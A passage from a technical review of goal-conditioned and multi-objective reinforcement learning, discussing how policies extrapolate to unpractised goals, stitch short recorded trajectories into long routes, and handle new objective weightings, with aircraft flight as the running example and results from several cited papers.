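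Park and colleagues prove that the list contains enough information for an optimal policy. For example, when each action has only one possible outcome, the policy can pick the action that leads to the state with the shortest remaining time to the goal. They also prove that two noisy observations of the same underlying goal have the same list.

Nobody can list the times from every state in a realistic task, so the practical method learns an approximation. It trains a value function with twin encoders, then gives the goal encoder's output to a separate policy as the command.

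The method raised average success on 13 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks to 41 per cent, from 34 per cent with ordinary coordinates. Success at moving two cubes rose from 35 to 60 per cent, but success at dribbling a ball fell from 47 to 31 per cent. On seven camera-based tasks, the method was best or joint best on five and scored zero on the other two, both puzzles, where using the original images gave 22 and 65 per cent. The group attributes those failures to a design that processes the goal image separately from the current view.

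These results mainly concern better learning from recordings. The test closest to extrapolation added random errors to the goals in three environments, and policies with the new description were more robust to them. A goal with such an error resembles a waypoint with an uncertain position more than one beyond the practised area. For a goal far outside that area, the network has to estimate the list from an unfamiliar input, and the proofs apply to true travel times, not to estimates.

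### A practised goal plus a familiar difference

Suppose a policy has practised flying an aeroplane to waypoints between 2 and 6 kilometres east, and the operator now sends it 8 kilometres east. The new waypoint is 2 kilometres beyond the practised one at 6, and the practised waypoints at 2 and 4 are also 2 kilometres apart. Training therefore covered both the waypoint at 6 and a difference of 2 kilometres, but never the two combined.

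In October 2026, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, applied this idea to robots that see through cameras and imitate human demonstrations. For each new situation and goal, the program retrieves a practised example, called the *anchor*, and calculates the difference δ. It then predicts with a *bilinear* formula, the dot product of one learned list that depends on the difference and another that depends on the anchor:

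prediction = f(δ) · h(anchor).

A two-by-two table shows why this can extrapolate. Each row stands for a difference, each column for an anchor, and each entry is the correct output for that pair. If every entry is a row number multiplied by a column number, the rows are proportional. So if the first row is 2 and 3, and the second row starts with 4, the missing entry must be 6. The actual formula adds several such products, so it can fit more complicated patterns but needs more known entries.

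The policy starts from random numbers and moves them gradually towards a suitable action, using the formula to predict each small movement rather than the action directly. This keeps alternative actions separate. If demonstrators passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that predicted the average of their actions would steer into it.

Jung and colleagues prove that the policy's error on new goals is at most a task-dependent constant times its error in training. The two main assumptions are that the bilinear pattern continues beyond the practised goals and that the differences needed at test time resemble those used in training.

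The policies were trained on goals in one region and tested on goals in another. In the pushing task, for example, the training targets lay up to 30 centimetres to one side of a centre line, and the test targets up to 30 centimetres to the other. The table gives success rates on the new goals for policies that work from camera images. The "symmetric" policy has a geometric symmetry built in, and the "earlier bilinear" one predicts a single action and chooses its anchors by a fixed rule.

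| Task | Ordinary | Symmetric | Earlier bilinear | Bilinear Flow Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube, fixed start | 28% | 66% | 99% | 100% |
| Pushing a cube, varied start | 34% | 59% | 57% | 83% |
| Moving a ball by hand, fixed start | 21% | 7% | 57% | 99% |
| Moving a ball by hand, varied start | 17% | 26% | 29% | 54% |
| Rotating a pen | 50% | 14% | 57% | 78% |
| Stacking cubes | 11% | 41% | 28% | 48% |
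| Picking up a cube | 45% | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| Average | 30% | 42% | 58% | 79% |
| Real robot, mug onto plate | 18% | – | 45% | 51% |
| Real robot, pipette into tube | 18% | – | 34% | 50% |

In simulation, the ordinary policy succeeded at practised goals 91 per cent of the time and the new one 97 per cent, so nearly all of the difference between them appeared outside the training range. Success also fell when the object's starting position varied, from 99 to 54 per cent in the ball task.

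The symmetric policy did much better when it received exact positions instead of images. It then succeeded on every new goal in both pushing settings, while the ordinary policy succeeded on 31 and 49 per cent. But the symmetry made almost no difference in the ball task with a fixed start, where the symmetric policy scored 27 per cent and the ordinary policy 26.

On the real robot, the best policy succeeded on 97 per cent of practised goals but failed on about half of the new ones. Failures were more common the farther the plate was from the practised area. Each method had only one training run on the robot, and the six-point lead over the earlier bilinear method on the mug task is within the margin of error.

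A more powerful network was not enough by itself to make the policies reliable on new goals. Replacing the simple network with a transformer, the design used in language models, raised the bilinear policy's success on new goals from 59 to 69 per cent but lowered the ordinary policy's from 30 to 20 per cent. All of these versions succeeded on at least 94 per cent of practised goals.

Jung and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a developer could check before letting the robot act. For the bilinear policy, one sign was high error on demonstrations held back from training. Saved versions of the policy in the worst fifth by this measure ranked about 48 percentile points worse on new goals than those in the best fifth. For the ordinary policy, low error on practised goals did not reliably predict low error on new ones. Unfamiliar differences between goal and anchor also predicted larger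 errors. Both checks predicted errors on recorded expert actions, which is easier than predicting whether a whole attempt will succeed.

### Heading, speed and altitude

Of these methods, only the penalty on differences between neighbouring goals has been tested on an aircraft, and only for interpolation. Whether the others would help an aircraft extrapolate depends on which part of the command is new.

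Heading is the most favourable case for generalising to unpractised goals. In still air an aeroplane flies the same way in every compass direction, so a designer can give the policy the difference between its present and commanded headings. A turn from 350 to 20 degrees then gives the policy the same input as a turn from 50 to 80. Practice on one heading therefore carries over to all others, but not to every size of turn. If the policy was trained on turns of up to 30 degrees, a turn of 150 is still new, because rotating the compass doesn't change the size of a turn.

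Wind breaks the rotational symmetry, because an aircraft crossing a west wind behaves differently from one flying into it. Including the wind in the state restores the symmetry, since the wind can then be rotated together with the aircraft and the goal. Mirror symmetry between left and right turns is less reliable, because a propeller can twist the aircraft one way.

No similar rule links one speed to another. Lift at a given wing angle grows with the square of airspeed. Suppose the policy practised speeds from 15 to 25 metres per second and the operator commands 12. At the angle that kept the aircraft level at 15, the wing would now produce only about 64 per cent of the lift needed, so the nose has to come up. Throttle can be harder to extrapolate. At practised speeds, slower flight may need less power, but near the stall it needs more, because drag rises steeply. A policy that continues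 the practised trend will reduce power when it should add it.

The bilinear method can fail in the same way. A command of 10 metres per second is a practised speed of 15 plus a difference of −5, which is also the difference between the practised speeds of 20 and 15. A check for unfamiliar differences could therefore pass the command even if the aircraft stalls at 11. The method assumes that the pattern at practised speeds continues at lower ones. That assumption fails at the stall speed, and flights above that speed contain little evidence of where it lies.

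Altitude also affects which speeds an aircraft can hold. At 3,000 metres the air has about 74 per cent of its density at sea level, so an aircraft that stalls at 11 metres per second at sea level stalls at about 12.8 there and cannot hold a steady 12. Designers can remove much of this difference by commanding *indicated airspeed*, which instruments derive from air pressure, because the wing stalls at nearly the same indicated speed at both altitudes. Engine power and the aircraft's speed over the ground still change with altitude, so the policy needs practice across the altitudes where it will fly.

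## New pairings of start and goal, and longer routes

Suppose a policy for flying an aeroplane is trained on recorded flights from P to Q and from Q to R, but none from P to R. If an operator commands it to fly from P to R, it must join the two routes, which is called stitching. Whether it flies to Q and then continues to R depends on how closely the flights arriving at Q match those leaving it, and on whether training passed any information between the two sets of flights.

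### How two flights can meet

Bortkiewicz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stitching by what the recordings contain. In *exact stitching*, one flight reaches the same state that another starts from. In *generalized stitching*, the two states don't match. For example, the flight from P may end near Q while the flight to R starts 50 metres higher on a different heading. The policy then has to get from the first state to the second.

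Mismatched waypoints are normal for aircraft. The paper compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room. The fly's path crosses itself much less often. An aeroplane's state also includes its speed, attitude and rotation, so two flights over the same spot rarely pass through the same state.

The joined route may also lead through states that no recording contains. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test *closed* if a policy can complete it entirely within familiar states, and *open* if a good solution is likely to leave them. Suppose every recorded flight took off with full tanks and covered one leg. An aeroplane that flies both legs without refuelling reaches R with less fuel than any recorded flight had there. The test is therefore open, even though the recordings cover every part of the route.

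### Why researchers expected bootstrapping to join flights

Methods that bootstrap, also known as temporal-difference (TD) methods, join flights explicitly. Suppose each leg takes 100 steps, γ is 0.99, and the policy receives a single reward of 1 on arrival. From the flights between Q and R, the value function learns that the goal R has a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, at Q. The training program can also update the value estimates along the flight from P to Q with R as the goal. Each step's estimate is then based on the estimate at the next step, working back from Q to P, where the estimate settles at about 0.13 even though no flight from P ever reached R.

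*Monte Carlo* methods learn only from what followed in the same episode. The contrastive critic is a Monte Carlo method because it pairs each step with later states from the same flight. Goal-conditioned imitation has the same restriction. A flight that ended at Q can supply Q or any earlier state as a goal, but never R. The training data therefore contain no example of a state near P paired with the goal R, and the policy's behaviour for that pairing depends on how the network happens to generalize.

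Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, argue that more data of the same kind can't supply the missing pairs of start and goal. In their counterexample, two policies collect data in an environment with five states. One policy goes from state 2 to state 3 and then somewhere other than state 4. The other goes through state 3 to state 4. Neither travels from state 2 to state 4, so that pair never appears in a training example, however many episodes the dataset contains.

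Suppose a third policy imitates the pooled recordings without knowing which policy made each one. At state 3 it sometimes turns towards 4, wherever it came from, so it sometimes travels from 2 to 4. The pooled data therefore contain enough information to solve the task. However, the state-goal pairs used in training follow a different distribution from the pairs that the pooled behaviour can achieve, and the standard guarantees of supervised learning apply only when training and test examples come from the same distribution. A bootstrapping method avoids this problem by passing the value of reaching 4 back through 3 to 2.

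Ghugare and colleagues found that a popular set of maze recordings already contained most of the start-goal pairs in its own test, so some earlier imitation methods that had seemed to stitch parts of different recordings together may not have needed to. When the researchers made new recordings without those pairs, two supervised methods struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped one of them, a transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

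Changing the goals did help. For a step on the flight from P, the program takes the recorded goal Q, finds a nearby state on another flight, and replaces Q with a later state from that flight, such as R. This improved one of the methods on five of six maze tasks. However, it needs a reliable measure of which states are close. Two aeroplanes that cross Q in opposite directions are close on the map, but one would have to turn around before it could follow the other.

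### Moving boxes across a grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested the belief that TD methods stitch and Monte Carlo methods don't. In their task, a program moves around a small square grid, picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. They trained TD and Monte Carlo versions of both a deep Q-network (DQN) and C-learning, a relative of contrastive learning. They also trained ordinary contrastive learning. Each method collected 500 million steps of its own experience. An attempt succeeded if every box ended on a target.

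The *Quarters* setting tests exact stitching. In training, the boxes start in one quarter of a 6 by 6 grid and have to go to a neighbouring quarter. In the test, they have to go to the diagonally opposite one. With a single box, the TD version of DQN was nearly perfect in both training and test, while contrastive learning and Monte Carlo C-learning did much worse in the test. That fits the traditional view. But DQN did worse in the test as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes it never succeeded.

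The failures came largely from unfamiliar states. The safe solution is to carry all the boxes to a neighbouring quarter before moving any of them to the last one. The program sometimes took one box ahead while the others were still behind, which spread the boxes over the grid in a way that never occurred in training. An aircraft policy trained to change altitude and speed only one after the other may similarly reach unfamiliar combinations of the two when a command changes both.

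In the *Few-to-Many* setting, some boxes start on their targets during training, so the program has to move only the others. In the test, it has to move all of them. The program receives the targets only as part of the goal, so every arrangement of boxes in the test is familiar from training. This makes the test closed, although the waypoints don't match.

Monte Carlo methods also stitched here. With three boxes, one of them already in place during training, the TD version of DQN lost almost no performance in the test, and contrastive learning and both versions of C-learning lost relatively little. Monte Carlo DQN did badly, probably because it explored poorly. Contrastive learning doesn't pass values from one episode to another, so Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the stitching happens in the network's internal representation of states.

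They then replaced the small critic, which had two layers of 256 units, with one that had eight layers of 1,024. This improved test results for both families, and critic size affected the results more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning. Ghugare and colleagues had found no benefit from extra layers, but they enlarged a policy that imitated fixed recordings, not a critic that learned from fresh experience. The comparison of critic sizes used only the Few-to-Many setting, so it doesn't show that a larger critic would solve the diagonal task with four boxes.

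### From short legs to long ones

A route of many legs is a new pairing as well, and a policy that joined legs reliably could practise short trips and then fly long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this ability *horizon generalization*. They link it to *planning invariance*, which means that the policy takes the same action whether the command is the final goal *g* or a waypoint *w* on the best route there:

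π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

Suppose a policy with this property flies the best route to any goal within five minutes, from any starting point. The best route to a goal eight minutes away passes through a point four minutes away. The policy takes the same action for both destinations, and that action is right because the nearer one is within five minutes. The same argument covers every goal up to ten minutes away. Repeating it extends the range to 20 minutes, then 40, and so on.

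Myers and colleagues prove that a policy can have this property if it always reduces a quasimetric distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality. The proof assumes that the policy is optimal on short legs everywhere, so short flights over one valley do not prepare it for a route through the next. The proof also assumes no errors. Because errors would accumulate in practice, the group measures η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles.

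On a simple navigation task, contrastive policies that measured straight-line distance between encodings had an η of about 0.5, and one with a quasimetric network had about 0.8. Myers and colleagues treat 0.5 as a critical value because each doubling of the distance also doubles the range of distances covered, so total success over all distances grows without limit when η is 0.5 or higher. Operators will care more about the chance of reaching one particular goal, which still falls with distance. If a policy always succeeds at one kilometre, then at eight kilometres, after three doublings, its chance of success is 51 per cent with an η of 0.8 and 12.5 per cent with an η of 0.5.

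The quasimetric network also kept more of its success than an ordinary contrastive network when the group trained a simulated four-legged ant and a humanoid on goals up to 10 metres away and tested them on goals up to 50 metres away. In the box grid, however, a quasimetric network learned more slowly and stitched worse. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect this is because every trip there takes equally long in both directions, so a network built to represent differences between directions has no advantage. Aircraft that climb slowly and descend fast are closer to the case quasimetrics were designed for.

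### Mazes recorded in short pieces

The most widely used tests of stitching are in *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for policies that learn from fixed recordings. In its "stitch" tasks, no recorded path is longer than four maze cells, and the policy may have to join up to eight of them to reach a goal. In the largest maze, start and goal can be 30 cells apart, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025).

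The table shows success rates for three simulated bodies: a sliding point, the ant and the humanoid. The hierarchical method, HIQL, learns one value function and uses it to train two policies. One chooses a nearby subgoal and the other moves the body towards it.

| Body and maze | Imitation | Contrastive | Quasimetric | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 23% | 0% | 80% | 74% |
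| Point, large | 7% | 0% | 84% | 13% |
| Point, giant | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Ant, medium | 45% | 53% | 59% | 94% |
| Ant, large | 3% | 11% | 18% | 67% |
| Ant, giant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Humanoid, medium | 29% | 36% | 18% | 88% |
| Humanoid, large | 6% | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| Humanoid, giant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Much of the difficulty is in joining short recorded paths into longer routes, since the same methods did far better in the same mazes when trained on longer recordings. In the large maze, the ant trained with the contrastive method succeeded 83 per cent of the time after training on long paths and 11 per cent after training on short ones. In the giant maze, the ant trained with the hierarchical method succeeded 65 per cent of the time with long paths and 2 per cent with short ones.

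The quasimetric method's strong results with the point depended on a predictable world. Park and colleagues built another maze the size of the large one, with holes that send the robot to one of several exits at random, including a dead end. The method's success rate fell from 84 to 9 per cent. The researchers explain that methods of this type give too much weight to lucky outcomes. In gusty wind, the same controls also have different effects on an aeroplane, so this weakness matters for flight.

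Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, tried to enable imitation to stitch without bootstrapping. Their method, BYOL-γ, trains the policy's encoder to predict the encoding of a state some random number of steps later in the same recording. This is meant to give Q and R similar encodings, because one often follows the other. A policy at P that receives the command R should then behave as if the command were Q, which it has learned to reach.

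The paper also points out that in contrastive learning, two states that never occur on the same path are paired only as negative examples, so training pushes their encodings apart even when one is easy to reach from the other. BYOL-γ, which uses no negative examples, raised the ant's success from 45 to 58 per cent in the medium maze and from 3 to 19 per cent in the large one. The humanoid's success in the same two mazes rose from 29 to 51 per cent and from 6 to 13 per cent. Predicting only the next state gave no average improvement over imitation.

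In the giant maze, Lawson and colleagues placed extra goals along the route to see how far each policy could get. BYOL-γ reached some goals more than four cells away, so it could join paths. Its success declined more slowly with distance than that of the other methods, but no method reached the far end.

### Generating goals beyond the end of a recording

Ghugare and colleagues' substitution joins only two recordings at a time. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) generate goals that may lie several recordings away. A *geometric horizon model* takes a state and an action and produces a state that might follow after a randomly chosen length of time.

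To train the model on the flight from P, the program picks a later state on that flight. Sometimes it uses this state as the correct answer, and at other times it uses the model's prediction of what would follow that state. If the state is near Q, the model may predict R, because it has also learned from flights that went on from there to R. The model therefore learns that R can follow from P. This is bootstrapping again, applied to predicted states instead of values.

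The policy then learns by ordinary imitation, with half of its goals taken from the recordings and half from the model. A recorded action at P can now be paired with the command R. Lawson and colleagues call the method TD-Aug. They recorded new paths for the point mazes, so the results below are not directly comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
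| Imitation, recorded goals only | 55% | 26% | 0% |
| With goals from a model trained without bootstrapping | 70% | 28% | 0% |
| With goals from a model that predicts one step at a time | 94% | 51% | 0% |
| With goals from TD-Aug | 99% | 97% | 54% |
| Quasimetric method | 88% | 89% | 54% |

The model trained without bootstrapping produced only goals within reach of a single recording, so it added little. The one-step model can in principle join paths, but its errors build up over hundreds of predictions. TD-Aug matched the quasimetric method in the giant maze, though its result there is an average of only three training runs, which differed widely. In the maze with random exits, TD-Aug succeeded 66 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the quasimetric method.

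These results complicate the finding that TD learning matters less than network size. In the Few-to-Many setting, the learner collected its own experience and every test state was familiar. In long mazes with short, fixed recordings, bootstrapping raised the success rate from 28 to 97 per cent. A developer whose only data are logged flights faces a problem closer to the maze experiment.

TD-Aug also raised average success from 13 to 52 per cent on robot-arm tasks that required several actions in a row. With an ant that saw only camera images, it raised success from 45 to 84 per cent in the medium maze but only from 12 to 28 per cent in the large one. HIQL still had a higher average across the two mazes, at 69 per cent compared with 56. *MSPR* (2026), another recent method with a single policy, succeeded 78 per cent of the time with the ant in the medium maze, compared with 93 per cent for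 HIQL. Choosing a subgoal on the way, as HIQL does, therefore seems to help.

### Letting a planner issue the waypoints

A separate planner can command Q first and then R when the aeroplane reaches Q, as a person did for the climbing turn in VVC-Gym. The operator then doesn't have to send the final destination to the policy, and each command stays within the distances that the policy practised.

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a planner to a trained policy without changing the policy's parameters. The planner searches for a chain of short hops between states, using the policy's own value function to estimate distances. In the giant maze, it raised HIQL's success rate from 0 to 80.9 per cent with the point agent and from 4.4 to 78.1 per cent with the humanoid. It also raised a non-hierarchical method's success rate with the point agent from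 0 to 98 per cent.

The humanoid's network could evidently already walk each leg of the route, since the network itself did not change. It failed because it headed the wrong way when given a distant goal. A planning-invariant policy would gain nothing from waypoints, so the improvement of 74 percentage points shows how far this one was from planning invariance. The result also suggests an easy test for developers whose policy misses a distant goal, which is to command the waypoints one at a time. If the policy then succeeds, that would point to a failure of stitching. If it fails on one leg, that would show where it needs more practice.

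The planner becomes responsible for identifying which legs the policy can fly, and one distance estimate that is much too short can send the aircraft along a route that doesn't exist. The policy must also fly each leg very reliably, because failures accumulate. A policy that completes each leg 95 per cent of the time completes an eight-leg route about 66 per cent of the time, if the failures are independent and the planner doesn't correct for them.

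A waypoint may need to specify more than a position. The ant in a maze can stop and turn round, but an aeroplane that reaches Q on the wrong heading may be in a state from which the policy has never flown to R, which is the mismatched waypoint problem again. The planner can avoid this by leaving room for a turn or, if the policy accepts such commands, by also specifying a heading and speed at Q.

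Learned planners make some of this work easier. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generative model to propose subgoals. It reports the best or nearly the best results on several stitch tasks, including the giant mazes for the ant and the humanoid, but the method does not replace bootstrapping in every setting. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) plans using predictions of where different policies would lead over long stretches. How well this works depends on the quality of those policies.

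An explicit planner has a practical advantage for aircraft because it produces a list of waypoints that an operator can check against terrain and airspace before the flight. But it can use only the places it has data on. On four further tasks, the graph-search planner brought only small gains because the recordings contained few states between the start and the goal. When it finds no reliable route, it gives the policy the final goal directly. On an aircraft, the policy would then receive a long-distance command, which is the kind it is least likely to follow.

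## Weightings and objectives never practised

A policy can handle most new weightings by flying roughly as it did for the nearest practised one, if similar weightings call for similar flights. For example, the command "time 0.51, fuel 0.49" should produce nearly the same flights as "time 0.5, fuel 0.5". But under some scoring rules, the best flight changes abruptly between two almost identical commands, so even a perfect policy has to switch its behaviour between them.

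### Where the best outcome jumps

In the three-plan example, a weighted sum selects plan C at a cost index of 49.9 and plan A at 50.1, so the trip becomes ten minutes shorter at a stroke. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization removes this jump if the airline can mix plans. Suppose it flies C on a share *c* of days and A on the rest. With the normalized shortfalls, the smooth formula is lowest at

c = (1 − w) + μ log( (1 − w) / w ),

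where *w* is the weight on time, μ is the amount of smoothing, and *c* stays at 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them. With μ = 0.1, the average trip changes as follows:

| Weight on time | Weighted sum (minutes) | Smooth Tchebycheff (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 67.8 |
| 0.49 | 70 | 65.1 |
| 0.5 | anything from 60 to 70 | 65 |
| 0.51 | 60 | 64.9 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 60 |

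In May 2026, Kubo and colleagues proved that the same holds far more generally. Each weighting has exactly one best set of average returns, which lies on the Pareto front. If J(w) stands for those returns, then for any two weightings

‖J(w) − J(w′)‖ ≤ L ‖w − w′‖,

where L is a constant that doesn't depend on the two weightings.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and allows policies that choose at random. It also requires a fixed amount of smoothing, an ideal point slightly beyond the best value of each objective, and weights that are all at least some δ > 0. As δ approaches zero, the constant L grows without limit.

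L can also be very large under ordinary settings. With μ = 0.1, a minimum weight of 0.1 and shortfalls of at most 1, the formula in the proof gives about 2.4 million. In the example, the outcome near equal weights moves only about 1.4 times as far as the weighting. The theorem therefore rules out jumps but doesn't give a useful limit on how steeply the outcome can change.

It also describes the best achievable outcomes, not what a neural network will do. Kubo and colleagues prove that the exact version of their algorithm keeps the policy itself continuous in the weighting after any finite number of updates, but give no such guarantee for the neural-network version. That version had the best average rank for hypervolume among six methods on eight tasks, but hypervolume doesn't measure whether the network's behaviour changes smoothly with the weighting.

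### Settings beyond the end of the front

The best plan also stops changing at each end of the table. Below a time weight of about 0.16, the airline should fly C every day, and lowering the weight further changes nothing because no slower, more economical plan exists. A learned policy should *saturate* in the same way, producing the most extreme outcome available for every weight beyond the limit.

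*The Operable Pareto Front* (Liao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of two drones whose onboard computers run tasks for people on the ground. Each second, the policy decides where the drones fly, which users they serve and how much of each user's computing they take over. Faster service uses more energy. The policy is a Decision Transformer, a sequence model like those used for language. It receives the desired outcome as an input and imitates recorded flights that achieved it.

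A setting here specifies a share of the cost rather than an importance, so a setting of 0.3 means flights in which delay makes up 30 per cent of the total, after rescaling. The flights available for training covered shares from 0.052 to 0.676, and the program rejected settings more than 0.05 outside that range, so the policy never practised a setting of 0.9. Liao and colleagues report that settings past the ends of the front don't produce more extreme outcomes than settings at the ends.

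Within the front, the rank correlation between settings and outcomes was 0.93. Liao and colleagues also measured *reach*, the difference in total delay between the most extreme outcomes a policy produces. The policy's reach was 601 seconds, compared with 616 for the search program that supplied the training flights. A rival trained on the same flights had a slightly higher correlation, 0.94, but a reach of only 413 seconds.

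Saturation can make much of a dial useless. When Liao and colleagues tried 21 evenly spaced settings, 12 added no distinct, non-dominated outcome. They then measured the outcomes the trained policy could reach and stretched the useful settings over the whole dial, without changing the network. After that, all 21 positions gave distinct outcomes in the right order. An aircraft developer could do the same for a dial that trades time against fuel, but would need to recalibrate it if a new payload or a different season moved the ends of the Pareto front.

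### Held-out weightings and changes in mid-flight

Few tests deliberately keep some weightings out of training. *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026), a robot study presented at the planning conference ICAPS, shows how easily a test of flexibility can be mistaken for a test of this kind. It adapts a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm. A language model converts the style of the instruction into a weighting. For example, "open the drawer carefully" becomes 0.3 on efficiency and 0.7 on safety, where safety means smooth movement with little effort. The policy receives the weighting through FiLM layers like those in the racing drone.

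As the instruction changed from "rapidly" through "swiftly", "balanced" and "carefully" to "precisely", efficiency fell and safety rose. At the two extremes, the policy performed nearly as well as specialists trained for one objective. Yang, Wu and Jing don't report excluding the five weightings from training, so the test shows that one policy can follow several weightings but doesn't show that it can follow new ones.

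There is also little evidence on weightings that change during an episode. The robot's double pirouette and the switched game of Tetris are encouraging, but each is a single demonstration. The most careful measurements concern an energy budget. Liao and colleagues' policy receives the amount of energy it may still use, and the program subtracts actual consumption every second. An operator can revise the budget during an episode by overwriting that number. The policy had practised with many different amounts remaining, so the revised number may well be similar to one it had practised with.

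Changing the budget moved consumption in the same direction. When the simulator made propulsion consume 50 per cent more mid-flight, the policy finished 0.6 per cent over budget on average, compared with 17 per cent for a fixed rule that didn't track consumption. However, the policy still exceeded the budget on 70 per cent of those flights, because it aims to match the budget and can finish above or below it.

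The form of the command also mattered. Liao and colleagues built a version that merged the delay and energy targets into one number. When they asked it for 70, 80 and 90 kilojoules, it used 54, 51 and 45. It therefore used less energy when it was allowed more, the opposite of what the operator would expect.

### Reusing policies trained for other weightings

A conditioned network relies on whatever generalization it learned in training to handle a new weighting. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) instead calculate how well stored policies would perform under the new weighting, then combine those policies.

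The method starts with *features*, φ, numbers that describe each step and from which any reward of interest can be built as a weighted sum, r = φ · w. For an aeroplane they might be the time and fuel used in the step. The *successor features* of a policy are the discounted sums of those numbers that it can expect to collect from now on:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ],

if the aircraft takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows that policy. The weights don't appear in ψ. When an operator supplies new ones, the program finds the value of each action by one multiplication and addition per feature, Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w, without any further flights.

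Suppose the developer has trained a fast policy and a frugal one. For each policy, the table lists the successor features of two possible actions, rescaled so that higher is better, and the actions' values under two new weightings.

| Policy followed afterwards | Action now | Time, fuel | Value at 0.6, 0.4 | Value at 0.3, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Open throttle | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
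| Fast | Ease throttle | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Frugal | Open throttle | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Frugal | Ease throttle | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

*Generalized policy improvement*, which GPI-LS also uses, takes the action with the highest value in the whole column. At "time 0.6, fuel 0.4" the aircraft opens the throttle, and at "time 0.3, fuel 0.7" it throttles back. The program repeats the calculation at every step, so the flight may follow the fast policy over one stretch and the frugal one over another. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well from every state as the best stored policy. It can do better than all of them when different policies are best in different states.

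Each calculation still assumes that after the next action, the aircraft will follow one stored policy to the end. A good compromise that requires several unfamiliar actions in a row, such as climbing early to cross a village quietly, may therefore never look worthwhile.

### How much a nearby weighting guarantees

Barreto and colleagues also bound the return that the combined policy can lose, compared with the best possible policy for the new weighting:

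loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × d + ε ).

Here φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, *d* is the distance from the new weighting to the nearest trained one, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The stored policies must be optimal for their own weightings, and the aircraft must respond to its controls as it did in training.

With γ = 0.99, features of size 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound without estimation errors is 200 × 0.1 = 20. If the reward never exceeds 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100, so the policy could lose up to a fifth of it. A distance of 0.1 is roughly the gap between the weightings (0.7, 0.3) and (0.63, 0.37). Eight well-placed policies would put every weighting of two objectives within that distance of a practised one. Lowering the bound from 20 to 5 would take 29 policies.

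Estimation errors are a bigger problem because the factor of 200 also multiplies ε. An error of 1 adds 200 to the bound, which makes it useless for a value that can only reach 100. To keep this term down to 20, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.1.

In practice, the method can do much better than the bound suggests. Barreto and colleagues defined 12 target positions for a simulated two-joint arm and trained on only four. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, and each weighting put 1 on a single target and 0 on the rest. Every untrained weighting was therefore about 1.4 away from the nearest trained one, too far for the bound to guarantee useful performance. Performance on the untrained targets still improved as the arm practised the four training targets. The successor features recorded the arm's distance from all 12 targets on every movement, whichever target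 it was practising.

The bound limits the loss in score, but it doesn't limit the error in arrival time or fuel burn. At a cost index of 49.9, plan C has a total cost of 5,993 and plan A has a total cost of 5,994. An aircraft that wrongly flies A increases the total cost by only 1, but it arrives ten minutes earlier and burns 500 kg more fuel than the command called for. An operator who needs the schedule or the fuel load to change gradually has to test those quantities directly.

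### Rewards written after training

Successor features require the developer to choose the features beforehand. If the developer left out noise, the operator cannot use the weights to request a quieter flight. *Forward-backward representations* learn the features from experience, and the operator can write an ordinary reward function after training.

The starting point is a measure of how much discounted time each policy will spend in every possible future state after taking a given action in a given state. The action's value under any reward is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over all states. As *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains, a policy can therefore be evaluated on a new reward without more training.

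A complete list of future states would be too long, so two networks compress it. The forward network, F, describes where an action leads, and the backward network, B, describes a state that the vehicle might reach. Training makes the dot product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) match how often the policy visits s′ relative to how often s′ appears in the training data. The input *z* is the command, a list of numbers that selects one policy from a continuous family.

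To turn a new reward into a command, the program takes a sample of recorded states, multiplies the backward description of each by its reward, and averages the results:

z = average of B(s) r(s).

The value of an action is then approximately F(s, a, z) · z, and the policy is already trained to choose actions that make this value large. If an operator wants an aeroplane to stay between 90 and 110 metres, the reward is 1 in that band and 0 elsewhere, and z is computed from the recorded states inside the band.

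The reward is new, but the policy was trained to follow commands, which are values of *z* drawn at random. This is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method only "pseudo reward-free". The policy should perform well on a new reward if the reward's command resembles those used in training and the networks are accurate for it.

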